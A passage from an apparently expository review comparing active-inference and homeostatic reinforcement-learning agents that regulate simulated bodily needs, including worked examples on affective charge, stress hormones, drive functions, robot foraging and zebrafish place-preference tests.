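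The results on the hard and middle thirds fit this explanation. The uniform agent apparently did equally badly on both, and the group used travel distance to rank the tied layouts by difficulty. Preference reweighting helped a little on the middle third and not at all on the hard third, where the resources were presumably further away. The main test may therefore have used layouts where the rule could not have helped. On the original layouts, the uniform agent averaged 67 steps, so "difficult" meant something much less severe there. Grimbly and colleagues acknowledge that the ties limit their ranking.

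Across all 72 layouts, precision routing also improved survival, and the two rules together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The interval for this interaction runs from 0.049 to 0.182 of an episode. If we use its midpoint, about 0.115, and the average preference effect of 0.080, preference reweighting would add only about 0.02 of an episode on its own (0.080 − 0.115/2), or roughly three steps, but about 0.14, or roughly seventeen steps, to an agent that already used precision routing. The group had planned these secondary analyses in advance. They suggest that an engineer who wanted the agent to live longer should use both rules and not expect much from preference reweighting alone.

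### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

In the earlier August example, shifting precision to thirst raised an agent's probability of drinking from 43 to 64 per cent. A uniform agent would also drink 64 per cent of the time if the program left its precision unchanged and added 0.85 to its score for drinking. Someone who watched the two agents make that choice a thousand times could not tell which was which.

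Different mechanisms can produce the same result, which biologists call *degeneracy*. This matters to anyone who uses these models to explain animals. If a thirsty rat ignores food and heads for water, its brain may have amplified the signals from its body, or it may have made water more attractive. Grimbly and colleagues conclude that reproducing the rat's behaviour in a model does not establish which of these happened. Degeneracy also matters to Solms's project. In the case-study paper, he and his co-authors write that "the crucial test here is one of mechanism, not of behaviour", because they argue that whether an agent feels anything depends on how it produces its behaviour.

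The problem is worst when the observer records only survival or a single choice. Someone who also recorded when each agent drank would see that agents with preference reweighting tend to keep more in reserve. Grimbly and colleagues propose measuring, as well as an animal's behaviour, its uncertainty about its body, its distance from its physiological limits and the range of bodily states it passes through. Such measurements need care, because in their own results on the 72 layouts each rule also affected the measures associated with the other.

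Interfering with the mechanism would be more decisive. Suppose an experimenter made the thirst readings pure noise and adjusted both agents' models to match. The precision-routing agent would lose its extra inclination to drink, because it would have no reliable thirst signal to sharpen. The preference-reweighting agent would keep most of its extra inclination, because it could still estimate its thirst by counting the steps since its last drink.

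## Active-inference agents that compute valence or stress

Precision routing and preference reweighting both change what a Cape Town agent does when it is thirsty, but neither gives it a variable that tracks how well things are going. Other researchers have added such a variable to active-inference agents, as valence in one case and as a stress hormone in another. These designs specify what valence could be in such an agent, though having the variable may not amount to feeling.

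### Valence as a change in confidence

In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) derive valence from policy precision (γ), which the Cape Town experiments hold fixed. Ryan Smith, a co-first author of the paper, collaborates with the Cape Town group.

Surprise alone doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones. An animal may be just as surprised to find food in an unlikely place as to find a predator there. Hesp and colleagues make the distinction using the agent's confidence in its plans, which they treat as the agent's own estimate of how well it is suited to its situation. A rise in confidence counts as good and a fall as bad.

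The agent starts with a probability for each plan, π₀, based on the plans' scores. It then receives an observation and takes account of how well each plan fits what has happened so far, which gives new probabilities, π̄. *Affective charge* is the resulting drop in the average score:

AC = Σ (π₀ − π̄) G

where the sum runs over all plans and G is a plan's expected free energy. Because lower scores are better, the charge is positive when the observation favours good plans. The agent stores its lack of confidence as β, with γ = 1/β, and subtracts the charge from β.

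The table starts from the earlier example, in which drinking scores 1, staying put scores 2 and γ is 1, so the agent drinks with probability 0.73. It shows one update after an observation that makes the drinking plan more credible and one after an observation that makes it less credible. The two updated probabilities are invented.

| | Before | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
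| Probability of the drinking plan | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Average score | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Affective charge | | +0.17 | −0.23 |
| β | 1 | 0.83 | 1.23 |
| γ | 1 | 1.20 | 0.81 |

If the agent faced the same two scores again, it would drink 77 per cent of the time after the good news and 69 per cent after the bad news, even though its preferences and senses have not changed.

So far valence only reflects confidence. Hesp and colleagues add an upper level to the model, where valence is a hidden state that the agent infers, much as it infers its thirst. Good valence predicts high confidence in plans, and bad valence predicts low confidence. The agent uses the affective charge as evidence of its valence, and its belief about valence then sets its confidence at the start of the next trial. After a run of bad outcomes, the agent is therefore cautious before it sees anything new.

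They tested this on a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze, adapting an earlier model by Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015). *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* had used that model to combine habits and planned behaviour in one scheme. One arm of the maze holds food, the opposite arm gives a shock, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm has the food. At first the rat checks the cue. While the food stays on the same side, the rat's confidence grows, its inferred valence turns positive and it starts going straight to the food. When the experimenters swap the two sides, its confidence drops, its valence turns negative and it returns to the cue.

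A lower γ only makes choices more random, so it doesn't fully explain why the rat returns to the cue. The rat also needs a reason to seek information, which the information term in expected free energy provides. The August agents in Cape Town ran without that term, so a fall in confidence would have made their choices more random but would not have led them to seek information.

Hesp and colleagues present the simulation as a first proof of principle, to be followed by fitting the model to behaviour and brain activity. Later theoretical papers have built on it. *Born to act* cites evidence that dopamine bursts encode changes in policy precision, and proposes that a feeling agent expects its affective charge to rise by default. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* also links affect to confidence in one's own actions, but cautions that it is still unclear which neural mechanisms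 could carry out the process.

Because π₀ and π̄ each add up to 1, the formula gives a charge of zero whenever all plans have the same score, whatever the agent observes. An AffectWorld agent dying of thirst, with the water beyond the reach of its plans, could therefore have zero affective charge in its last steps. A negative valence inferred earlier might persist at the upper level, but those steps would not make it more negative. Affective charge measures whether the agent's prospects of acting well are improving, and those prospects can stay the same while the agent is in a terrible state.

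### Acting before a deficit

The rat in the maze has preferences about food and shocks, but no bodily reserves that deplete over time. *Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed forms of interoceptive control using Active Inference* (Tschantz, Barca and colleagues, 2022) models the regulation of bodily variables such as temperature, thirst and hunger. Its simulations show that homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed regulation correspond to three different generative models. The paper also simulates some of the ways regulation can fail.

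*Homeostatic* control is a reflex. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, explain how a reflex fits the theory. The agent has a fixed prior belief that its body is at a set point, and it acts to make its sensations agree with that belief. If the belief is a bell curve centred on the set point μ with variance σ², and the body's reading is x, the free energy is, apart from a constant,

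F = (x − μ)²/2σ²

The agent can lower F only by moving x towards μ, for example by sweating. This involves no planning, and F exceeds its minimum only once x has left the set point, so the reflex always comes after the disturbance.

*Allostatic* control moves the set point in advance. *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper on fatigue and depression, gives the example of long exposure to strong sunlight, which first heats the body and later dehydrates it. A brain that predicts this can temporarily change the belief behind the reflex, so that the reflex starts correcting before a problem develops. The brain may even push the body away from its usual state, as when heart rate and hormone levels change before a possible fight.

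*Goal-directed* control uses expected free energy to compare plans. An agent that predicts it will overheat can walk into the shade.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the ideal body temperature is 37.0 °C, the sun adds 0.4 degrees per step, and the reflex removes half of the gap between the current temperature and the set point. The allostatic agent has lowered its set point to 36.6 °C before the sun comes out. These numbers do not come from Tschantz and colleagues.

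| Agent | Before the sun | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.7 | 37.8 |
| Allostatic | 36.6 | 37.0 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 37.4 |
| Goal-directed, already in the shade | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |

The allostatic agent has the same reflex as the homeostatic one, but it never strays more than 0.4 degrees from the ideal, while the homeostatic agent ends up 0.8 degrees too hot. It does this by being too cool beforehand, which would have no benefit if the sun never came out. The goal-directed agent does best in this example, but only because there is shade within reach and it has time to get there.

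In these terms, the Cape Town agents are goal-directed. They have no reflexes that slow their hunger or thirst, so they can regulate either need only by going somewhere. In the August model, they act before a need becomes dangerous, but mainly because their preferences peak at a full level, which makes any shortfall worth correcting. They do not stock up for a drought ten steps away, because they plan only three steps ahead.

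Preference reweighting is also reactive, because it makes water more attractive only after thirst has grown. An allostatic version would make water more attractive before the agent set off across dry ground. It would need a model that could predict the crossing and a body that could store more than one trip's worth of water.

The Cape Town agents also lack the routine level of control whose failure, in Solms's theory, could bring on feeling. Every need goes through the planner at every step.

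### A stress hormone driven by surprise

The agent introduced earlier, which has two needs, energy and company, is also based on *allostasis*. Imran Khan and Robert Lowe of the University of Gothenburg built it for *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*. They gave it a simulated stress hormone, which they call cortisol, and tested whether the hormone helped it stay alive.

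Both needs, energy and company, range from 0 to 1 and fall by 0.03 per step. Eating raises energy by 0.4 if food is present, and playing does the same for company if a friend is present. Food and a friend each have a 20 per cent chance of appearing at every step, and exploring guarantees that both will be there on the next one. The agent senses its energy only through a hunger signal, which it receives when energy is below a set point that starts at 0.7. A loneliness signal works the same way for company.

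The agent infers which of three motivational states it is in (hungry, playful or satisfied) from these signals and from seeing food or a friend. Because these are values of a single hidden state, its model cannot represent being hungry and lonely at once. A Cape Town agent has a separate belief about each need, so it can represent two severe deficits together.

Cortisol depends on two things: whether the latest observation was more surprising than the one before, and how undecided the agent is between its actions. Khan and Lowe write

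cortisol now = cortisol before + change in surprise + (1 − gap between best and worst action)

where the gap is close to 1 if one action is clearly best and close to 0 if all look alike. The hormone then does two jobs. It moves the set point for energy, and it slows the rate at which the agent revises its model of how its actions change its state. With cortisol at 0.4, for example, the learning rate falls from 0.05 to 0.03.

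Khan and Lowe compared four agents to separate the two jobs, running each agent ten times for 300 steps per run. The survival figures are averages with standard errors.

| Agent | Share of the run survived | Eat / play / explore (% of actions) | Median comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed set point, no learning | 41 ± 7% | 13 / 87 / 0 | 49% |
| B: fixed set point, learning | 68 ± 7% | 32 / 33 / 35 | 75% |
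| C: cortisol moves the set point, no learning | 89 ± 4% | 15 / 85 / 0 | 96% |
| D: cortisol moves the set point and slows learning | 96 ± 4% | 35 / 32 / 33 | 81% |

*Comfort* measures how close both needs stay to their set points. Moving the set point more than doubled survival among the agents that could not learn, and raised survival more than learning alone did. The difference between C and D is within the noise for ten runs. D also neglected company, and a lack of company could not kill it.

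According to Khan and Lowe, agent D's cortisol rises early, when the world is unfamiliar, and this raises its set point. The agent then gets the hunger signal at a higher level of energy, so it builds up a reserve while it learns. As its model improves, cortisol falls and the set point comes down again.

The effect is surprisingly large, given that agent C's set point rose on average only from 0.70 to 0.81. At a loss of 0.03 per step, that brings the hunger signal forward by about four steps. Food was not scarce, since the agent needs a successful meal only about every 13 steps and food turns up by chance once in five. Agent A starved mainly because it spent 87 per cent of its time playing. Agent C played almost as much, but the slightly earlier signal evidently changed the timing of its meals enough to prevent starvation.

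But an engineer could have raised the set point by hand. Khan and Lowe did not include an agent with a constant set point of 0.81 and no cortisol, which would have shown whether the benefit comes from responding to surprise or just from a higher set point. This comparison matters more because the 20 per cent odds in their world never change. Individual steps are unpredictable, but there are no better or worse periods for a moving set point to follow. Making food scarce halfway through would better test adaptation to changing conditions.

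The program also cannot have computed exactly what the printed equations say. The indecision term is never negative, so even at 0.1 per step it would add 30 to cortisol over a full run, yet the reported averages lie between 0.27 and 0.49. The program must have scaled cortisol, capped it or let it decay. The equation for the set point divides the old value by (1 + change in cortisol), so a rise of 0.1 in cortisol would lower the set point from 0.70 to 0.64, but in the results the set point rises with stress.

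Khan and Lowe prefer agent C to agent D because agent C managed with less cortisol, and prolonged stress harms real animals. In the simulation, though, high cortisol does not directly harm the agent. They acknowledge this and plan to add metabolic penalties, and eventually to put the model into robots.

They also plot the change in surprise over time and label it "affective valence", citing Hesp and colleagues. This measure can be positive or negative, with rising surprise treated as negative, but it differs from affective charge. When an agent unexpectedly finds plenty of food, its surprise jumps, so this measure is negative. Affective charge could be positive in the same case if finding the food favoured the agent's better plans.

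### What the Cape Town agents have and lack

The table compares the maze agent and the stress agent with the two sets of Cape Town agents. It leaves out the simulations by Tschantz and colleagues, which compare kinds of control for bodily variables and do not include several competing needs.

| | Hesp and colleagues | Khan and Lowe | Cape Town, August 2026 | Cape Town, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
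| Bodily needs | None that run down | Energy and company; only energy is lethal | Hunger, thirst and oxygen; oxygen is not lethal | Hunger, thirst and oxygen, all lethal |
| Do needs compete? | No | Yes, for time | Yes, for time and place | Yes, for time and place |
| Precision that varies | Policy precision | Neither kind; cortisol moves a set point and the learning rate | Likelihood precision | Likelihood precision, in the agents that use routing |
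| Variable for valence | Yes, inferred from affective charge | Change in surprise, which also feeds into cortisol | None | None |
| What the agent learns | Which side the food is on | How its actions change its motivational state | What its body readings and the grid's cues mean | What its body readings mean |

Grimbly and colleagues say that earlier active-inference models used precision to regulate the body, but that the agents did not reallocate it among competing needs from one step to the next. The comparison supports this claim. It also shows that the Cape Town agents lack a valence variable such as affective charge. Affective charge is close to the fluctuating confidence in which Solms and colleagues locate affect.

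The group could not get affective charge by recording γ alone, because γ never changes. The August agents draw their plans with probabilities that depend only on the scores. Affective charge compares those probabilities with revised ones that also reflect how events have turned out. To use the measure, the group would have to add the revised probabilities and let γ respond to the difference between the two sets.

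A single charge for the whole agent would still not satisfy Solms, because he holds that the badness of suffocation and the badness of thirst must stay distinct. Suppose an agent in the water is deciding whether to drink or leave. The August planner scores each plan by adding up one part per channel, so the two plans might score as follows, again with invented numbers.

| | Drink | Leave the water |
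|---|---|---|
| Thirst part of the score | 1 | 3 |
| Oxygen part of the score | 3 | 1 |
| Total score | 4 | 4 |
| Probability before the news | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability after the news | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The news makes the agent much more likely to leave the water. Its affective charge is zero because both plans have the same total score. But we can also apply the formula to each part of the score separately. For thirst it gives (0.5 − 0.2) × 1 + (0.5 − 0.8) × 3 = −0.6, and for oxygen it gives +0.6. The agent's prospects have become worse for thirst and better for breathing, and these changes cancel out in the total.

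An agent that kept these parts separate would have a signed quantity for each need, linked to the agent's confidence in its plans, which none of the agents in the comparison has. This would take only a little extra arithmetic at each step. However, the agent's single γ would still respond to the total, so the separate values would affect behaviour only if the designers also used them for something else, such as deciding which need the agent senses more precisely. Agents that learn from reward have a similar problem, since their designers usually combine all the needs into one number before learning begins.

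## Agents that turn bodily needs into reward

A reinforcement-learning agent tries out actions and repeats the ones that bring reward, so its designer must decide what counts as a reward. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, the designer bases the reward on the agent's bodily needs. The agent is rewarded when those needs move closer to their ideal levels and punished when they move away.

### Reward as a fall in drive

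Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one axis for each need, such as blood sugar or temperature. The ideal levels form a second point, the set point. *Drive* measures how far apart the two points are:

D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of need i, h*ᵢ is its set point, and n and m are numbers that shape the drive. The reward for a meal or a drink is the fall in drive that it causes:

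r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and an agent is 3 units short of food and 6 units short of water. Its drive is √(3⁴ + 6⁴), or 37.1. A drink that restores two units lowers the drive to 18.4, for a reward of about 19. A meal that restores two units lowers it only to 36.0, for a reward of 1.1. If the agent had not been thirsty, the same meal would have lowered its drive from 9 to 1, for a reward of 8.

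Thirst makes food less rewarding in this example because n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. Keramati and Gutkin chose this condition to match what biologists observe in animals, where hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. If n and m are both 1, the drive is the plain sum of the deficits, and the meal and the drink both earn 2 whatever the state of the other need. (Keramati and Gutkin call this case the Euclidean distance, but with several needs that requires n and m to be 2.)

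They also prove that an agent that collects as much reward as possible keeps its body as stable as possible, provided that it discounts the future. In discrete steps, with each reward worth a fraction λ of the same reward one step earlier, the rewards over an endless life add up to

D₀ − (1 − λ)(D₁ + λD₂ + λ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives that follow. The agent can't change D₀, so it earns the most by keeping the later drives low. Without discounting, only the first and last drives would matter. An agent that went from a drive of 10 to a near-fatal 18 and then to 2 would earn −8 + 16 = 8, the same as one that went straight from 10 to 2. With λ at 0.9, the detour earns only 6.4.

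An agent can learn to act before it has a deficit. Alcohol cools the body, and animals that repeatedly receive a cue before an alcohol injection learn to warm themselves when the cue appears. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early reduced its total deviation over the following day. This is the allostatic control described earlier, but here the agent learns when to use it.

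### A four-legged body and an unbalanced diet

Keramati and Gutkin's agents choose between a few actions, such as pressing one of two keys. Researchers have used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network selects the actions, to give such agents much more complex bodies. Yoshida (2018) built agents that learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilise their vital variables from a single kind of internal reward. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) found in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* that a reduction in drive performed best as a reward, and that adaptive behaviour could emerge from motor control alone.

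In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. The robot needs two nutrients, red and blue, which it gets from coloured balls scattered around a walled field. Each nutrient level falls by 0.00015 per 0.05-second step, and a ball restores 0.1. The robot dies if either level moves more than 1 above or below its set point, so it can die from eating too much as well as too little. Without food, it would starve about five and a half minutes after starting at the set point.

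The network receives the positions of the joints, the distances to nearby food and the two nutrient levels, and outputs a force for each joint. The reward is 100 times the fall in the nutrient levels' squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting the torso. The team added these penalties to help training, so the robot's learning to walk upright was not driven entirely by bodily need.

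The trained robot walked to food and picked whichever colour it was short of. Training took up to 150 million steps, or nearly three months of simulated time. An August Cape Town agent gets at most 6,000 steps on a layout, but it starts with a model of its body and never has to learn to walk.

Yoshida and colleagues then offered the trained robots only one food, with too much of one nutrient and too little of the other. Nutritional biologists use this test on animals and distinguish three responses. The table shows them for an invented case in which an animal needs 100 units of each nutrient but its only food has twice as much of the red nutrient as the blue one.

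| Response | Red eaten | Blue eaten | What the animal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 120 | 60 | Gets as near the target as it can |
| Equal distance | 133 | 67 | Stops when its excess of red equals its shortage of blue |
| No interaction | 200 | 100 | Eats until it has enough blue, and ignores the red |

Researchers have seen all three in locusts. The robots showed closest distance with an ordinary metabolism, equal distance when their bodies could convert a surplus of one nutrient into the other, and no interaction when their bodies immediately discarded any surplus red. The metabolism largely explains the last two results. But Yoshida and colleagues also moved the ordinary robots from closest distance towards no interaction without changing their metabolism, by giving blue up to 16 times the weight of red in the drive. The reported averages include only robots that survived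 the test, so they don't show how often a response was fatal.

The same approach has inspired broader claims. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, a preprint, concludes that an agent can keep acquiring skills with its body as the only source of motivation. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* discusses whether exploration and a model of the world might emerge in the same way, and proposes a hypothetical architecture.

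### Robots with pleasure as a separate quantity

Animals also work for things that meet no bodily need, such as saccharin. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste how much a food will lower drive, and calculates the reward from that estimate. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to press a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. For very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus to the reward. Their simulated agent then keeps eating past its set point and settles at a level above it.

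Some designers separate pleasure from need more fully. This separation also matters to the Cape Town group's proposed place-preference test. Cos-Aguilera, Cañamero and colleagues (2013) suggested in *Hedonic Value* that fixed rewards may be too simple for agents in changing surroundings. Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) trained an abstract version of a mobile robot that had bodily needs and also preferred some actions because they were pleasant.

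In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) used a physical Nao, a small humanoid robot, in an arena two metres square. The robot had two needs, energy and hydration, which it met by reaching for red and green plastic balls. Both deficits grew steadily, and if either reached 100 the robot "died". Starting from deficits of 20, it had 3 minutes and 20 seconds to find both resources.

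In this robot, pleasure changes how strongly visible objects attract it. The urge to satisfy a need is

urge = deficit + deficit × α × cue

where the cue is the apparent size of the nearest suitable ball and α is the strength of pleasure. Suppose the energy deficit is 50 with no food in sight, and the hydration deficit is 45 with a drink in view at a cue size of 1. With α at 0.1, the urge to drink is 49.5 and the robot looks for food. With α at 0.35, the urge to drink is about 61 and the robot drinks first.

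Lewis and Cañamero held α at one of three values or let a simulated hormone control it. The program released the hormone whenever the robot's situation began to improve, for example at the first bite of a meal. Half of the extra hormone decayed within 3.3 seconds, and α returned towards 0.1. The team ran ten tests of each version in each of two arenas, with each test lasting up to six minutes. One arena was easy, and in the other a box between the food and the drink blocked the view from one to the other. They scored discomfort from 0 to 100 and counted a dead robot as 100.

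| Value of α | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, divided arena | Deaths, divided arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.10 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 of 10 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 of 10 |
| Fixed at 0.60 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 of 10 |
| Controlled by the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 of 10 |

No robot died in the easy arena, where stronger pleasure only made the robot more comfortable. In the divided arena, the robot with the weakest pleasure usually died because it left the food when thirst became its greater need, before it had eaten enough to last the trip to the water and back. Stronger pleasure kept robots eating but could also distract them with balls they did not need.

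Linking pleasure to need satisfaction worked better on average than the lowest fixed setting, but a constant α of 0.35 produced less discomfort in both arenas. The hormone faded so quickly that the robot probably spent much of its time close to the lowest setting. Each version had only ten runs, so the gap between nine deaths and two is the only difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

In a third experiment, the program released a fixed extra amount of hormone whenever the robot ate or drank, regardless of how much it needed to. Lewis and Cañamero conclude from all three experiments that pleasure can help a robot stay viable and adapt its behaviour, even when it has nothing to do with need.

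### Can needs be added up?

Lewis and Cañamero combined two needs into one discomfort score, based on the geometric mean of how much the robot has left of each resource. If either resource runs out, the mean is zero and discomfort is 100. They rejected the ordinary average of the deficits because a robot that had died of thirst with a full supply of energy would have deficits of 100 and 0 and score only 50, while a living robot with two deficits of 60 would score 60.

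Solms and colleagues make a similar objection with their example of an animal in a burning building. The animal could lower its total need, which is 16 out of 20, by escaping the heat, but still suffocate. They add that such a sum hides hard limits on survival and trade-offs that depend on the situation.

The objection is correct if the score is a plain sum of the deficits. The table compares four ways of scoring the same two deficits. Either deficit is fatal at 10, and a lower score is better.

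| Overheating, suffocation | Plain sum | Euclidean distance | Sum of fourth powers | Sum of −ln(1 − deficit/10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 10 | 7.1 | 1,250 | 1.4 |
| 1, 9 | 10 | 9.1 | 6,562 | 2.4 |
| 8, 8 | 16 | 11.3 | 8,192 | 3.2 |
| 9, 9 | 18 | 12.7 | 13,122 | 4.6 |
| 1, 10 (dead) | 11 | 10.0 | 10,001 | Infinite |

The plain sum gives two moderate deficits the same score as one mild and one nearly fatal deficit, and it ranks the dead animal above the living one with deficits of 8 and 8. Euclidean distance separates the first two rows correctly but still ranks death above 8 and 8. Fourth powers correct that error but still rank death above 9 and 9. For two needs measured in whole units, the power has to be at least 7 to rank every living state above death. If needs can come arbitrarily close to the limit, no fixed power is enough. The penalty in the last column grows without bound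 as a deficit approaches 10, so it always ranks living states above death.

But the last column is also a sum, and so is the logarithm of Lewis and Cañamero's geometric mean, apart from a constant. Adding needs is safe if each one first passes through a sufficiently steep function. The mistake in the burning building is to add them on a linear scale, because an animal can't make up for a lack of air by being cool. A linear scale can still be right for some bodies, such as Yoshida and colleagues' robots with the converting metabolism, in which a surplus of one nutrient does make up for a shortage of the other.

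Steepness matters in practice when the reward is the fall in drive. A dead agent earns nothing further, but neither does a living one whose drive stays constant, so dying reduces the total reward no more than staying forever at the same drive would. Yoshida and colleagues' reward uses the squared distance from the ideal levels. A robot that starves of red with its blue level perfect dies at a squared distance of 1, while one that lives on with both levels at −0.8 stays at 1.28. Unless the program adds a penalty for death, starving therefore earns more homeostatic reward than surviving in that state. Their robots could usually avoid both outcomes by eating, but a designer who expected long shortages would need to add such a penalty.

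If death carries an infinite penalty, an agent can't choose between a plan with a 1 per cent risk of death and one with a 50 per cent risk, because both have an infinite expected penalty. The penalty therefore has to be large but finite, and someone has to choose its size.

A designer could also avoid adding an agent's needs together. Lewis and Cañamero's robot compares its urges and acts on the strongest one it can act on. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes social robots in which each need produces no motivation until it passes its own threshold. But serving the largest need is not safe either. A robot can die by abandoning a meal too early, and the AffectWorld agent in the earlier example drowns if it goes straight for the water when thirst is its largest need.

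The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston offered a more principled answer in 1986. They argued that the common currency for an animal's activities is their effect on its expected future reproductive success. AffectWorld agents don't reproduce, so the nearest equivalent is the probability of surviving to the last step. This probability depends partly on where the agent is, so it can't be calculated by adding deficits. Two equally thirsty agents have the same drive, because drive depends only on the body, but one may be beside the water and almost sure to survive while the other is too far away to reach it in time.

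A reinforcement learner chooses by *value*, the total reward it expects from its present situation onwards. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the agent learns values for combinations of bodily state and surroundings, so the value of a drink can depend on how long it takes to reach and what happens to the other needs on the way. This answers the complaint that a single number hides trade-offs that depend on the situation.

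Solms and colleagues concede that their agent ranks its plans by one number, but they argue that the underlying model keeps the needs distinct and ensures that each is met in its own right. Homeostatic reinforcement learning can also keep needs distinct. Keramati and Gutkin give each need its own axis, and Yoshida and colleagues' network receives a separate reading for each nutrient. The claim that the model ensures each need is met is too strong. In the foraging paper, Grimbly and colleagues describe the agent's preferences as soft, so even a fully depleted need carries a finite penalty, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. The argument about the burning building gives good reason to reject a linear drive, but it does not favour active inference over reward.

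### Differences of notation and differences of structure

Grimbly and colleagues say that homeostatic reinforcement learning differs from their work because it relies on a hand-designed reward and directs behaviour through reward rather than precision. The first contrast is weak, because the Cape Town agents' preferences are also hand-designed.

Keramati and Gutkin show how close agents that turn bodily needs into reward are to active-inference agents. They suppose that evolution has made a species occupy each bodily state with a probability proportional to e^(−D), where D is the state's drive. The surprise of being in a state is then its drive plus a constant. If a designer gives an active-inference agent these probabilities as its preferences, and the agent's readings are accurate, its expected utility is the negative of the expected drive, plus a constant. The set point is then the agent's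 most preferred reading.

In *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), who include Friston, make the same connection and propose *interoceptive AI*, a framework that covers both families. They recommend that designers give an agent internal variables that are separate from the outside world, more stable than that world, and the source of the agent's primary reward. They hope that such variables would help an agent decide when to explore and help it retain old skills while learning new ones. They report no experiments, but Yoshida and colleagues' robot and the Cape Town agents would both be closely related to the agents they propose.

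In the reported August runs, the agents ranked plans by expected utility alone. Apart from their noisy readings, they worked like a reward-based planner with a known model of the body. The October agents differ more from such a planner because their score includes information gain, which has no counterpart in a reward that depends only on drive. For Keramati and Gutkin, the most important difference between the two approaches is the level of explanation. They regard the free-energy theory behind active inference as an account of what problem the brain solves, and their own theory as an account of the steps it takes to solve it. They add that active inference arrives at behaviour through approximate inference and does not need a separate concept of reward, while their agent must compute a reward to regulate its body.

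The two families also differ in how they represent uncertainty about the body. The Cape Town agents have an explicit probability for each need level, so the researchers can vary the precision of each reading. Yoshida and colleagues' network receives its nutrient levels directly and has no precision term to vary. Their robot learned to move and forage without a built-in model of its body.

Designers of either family of agents can choose how the needs interact. The August planner's score is a sum with one term per channel, which corresponds to setting m to 1, so being very thirsty does not by itself make the agent value food less. In Keramati and Gutkin's drive, m is greater than 1, so being very thirsty does lower the value of food. Precision routing restores some of this effect in the planner by giving the most urgent need more weight and the others less.

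Nobody has run the comparison that would separate the effects of these differences. Hodson and colleagues compared active inference with reward-based planning in 2023, but all their agents knew their needs exactly. Grimbly and colleagues compared active-inference agents only with one another. A matched test would put both kinds of agent in AffectWorld with the same noisy readings, body model, map and three-step horizon, and derive the reward from the same preferences. A reward-based planner that used the uniform agent's beliefs and ignored information should behave like the uniform agent under the August score, so any gap in survival would point to an error in the code. The researchers could then add an interacting drive, precision routing and information gain one at a time.

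A network that learns everything by trial and error would need a separate comparison that gives it a memory for interpreting noisy readings and accounts for how much training it used. The most informative comparison for the attentive agent is with the planner that has uniform precision and an interacting drive. If that planner survived just as long, the advantage of routing would come from letting an urgent need suppress the others, which a designer can achieve without changing the agent's senses.

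## The proposed place-preference test

Survival times don't show whether an agent feels anything, so in the case-study paper Solms and colleagues turn to a behavioural test from animal research. Researchers give an animal a drug in a particular place and later check whether it goes back there. The drug has no nutritional value, so if the animal returns, many scientists infer that it liked how the drug made it feel.

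### The test in zebrafish

Researchers call this *conditioned place preference*. *Conditioned place preference behavior in zebrafish* (Mathur, Lau and Guo, 2011) describes a version that needs only one exposure to the drug. The tank has two compartments that look different, with an alley between them. Afterwards, the fish prefer the compartment where they were exposed to the drug.

The nicotine version in *Nicotine-induced conditioned place preference involves dynamic changes in DNA methylation and hydroxymethylation* takes five days. On the first day, each fish swims freely for ten minutes while the researchers note which half of the tank it prefers. On each of the next three days, they confine it to that half for 20 minutes without the drug, then to the other half for 20 minutes with nicotine in the water. On the fifth day, the fish swims freely again without nicotine, so if it now spends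 more time in the half it used to avoid, the change must come from what it has learned.

Nicotine might also change how a fish swims, regardless of where the fish received it. *Behavioral and Molecular Analysis of Nicotine-Conditioned Place Preference in Zebrafish* describes a control for this, a group that received nicotine in one half of the tank on two days and in the other half on the third. Another group went through the same routine without nicotine.

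Food can produce a place preference too. In *Bold zebrafish (Danio rerio) learn faster in a classical associative learning task*, fish received brine shrimp whenever one of two light patterns lit the tank. Solms and colleagues do not count this kind of learning as evidence of feeling, because natural selection has equipped animals to pursue food. Evolution did not prepare zebrafish to seek cocaine, so Solms and colleagues think the intuitive explanation is that the fish like it. They add that zebrafish, like all vertebrates, have separate brain circuits for eating out of hunger and eating for taste, and that people report pleasure when the taste circuit is active. The place is not essential, since researchers could teach the fish to associate the drug with a sound instead.

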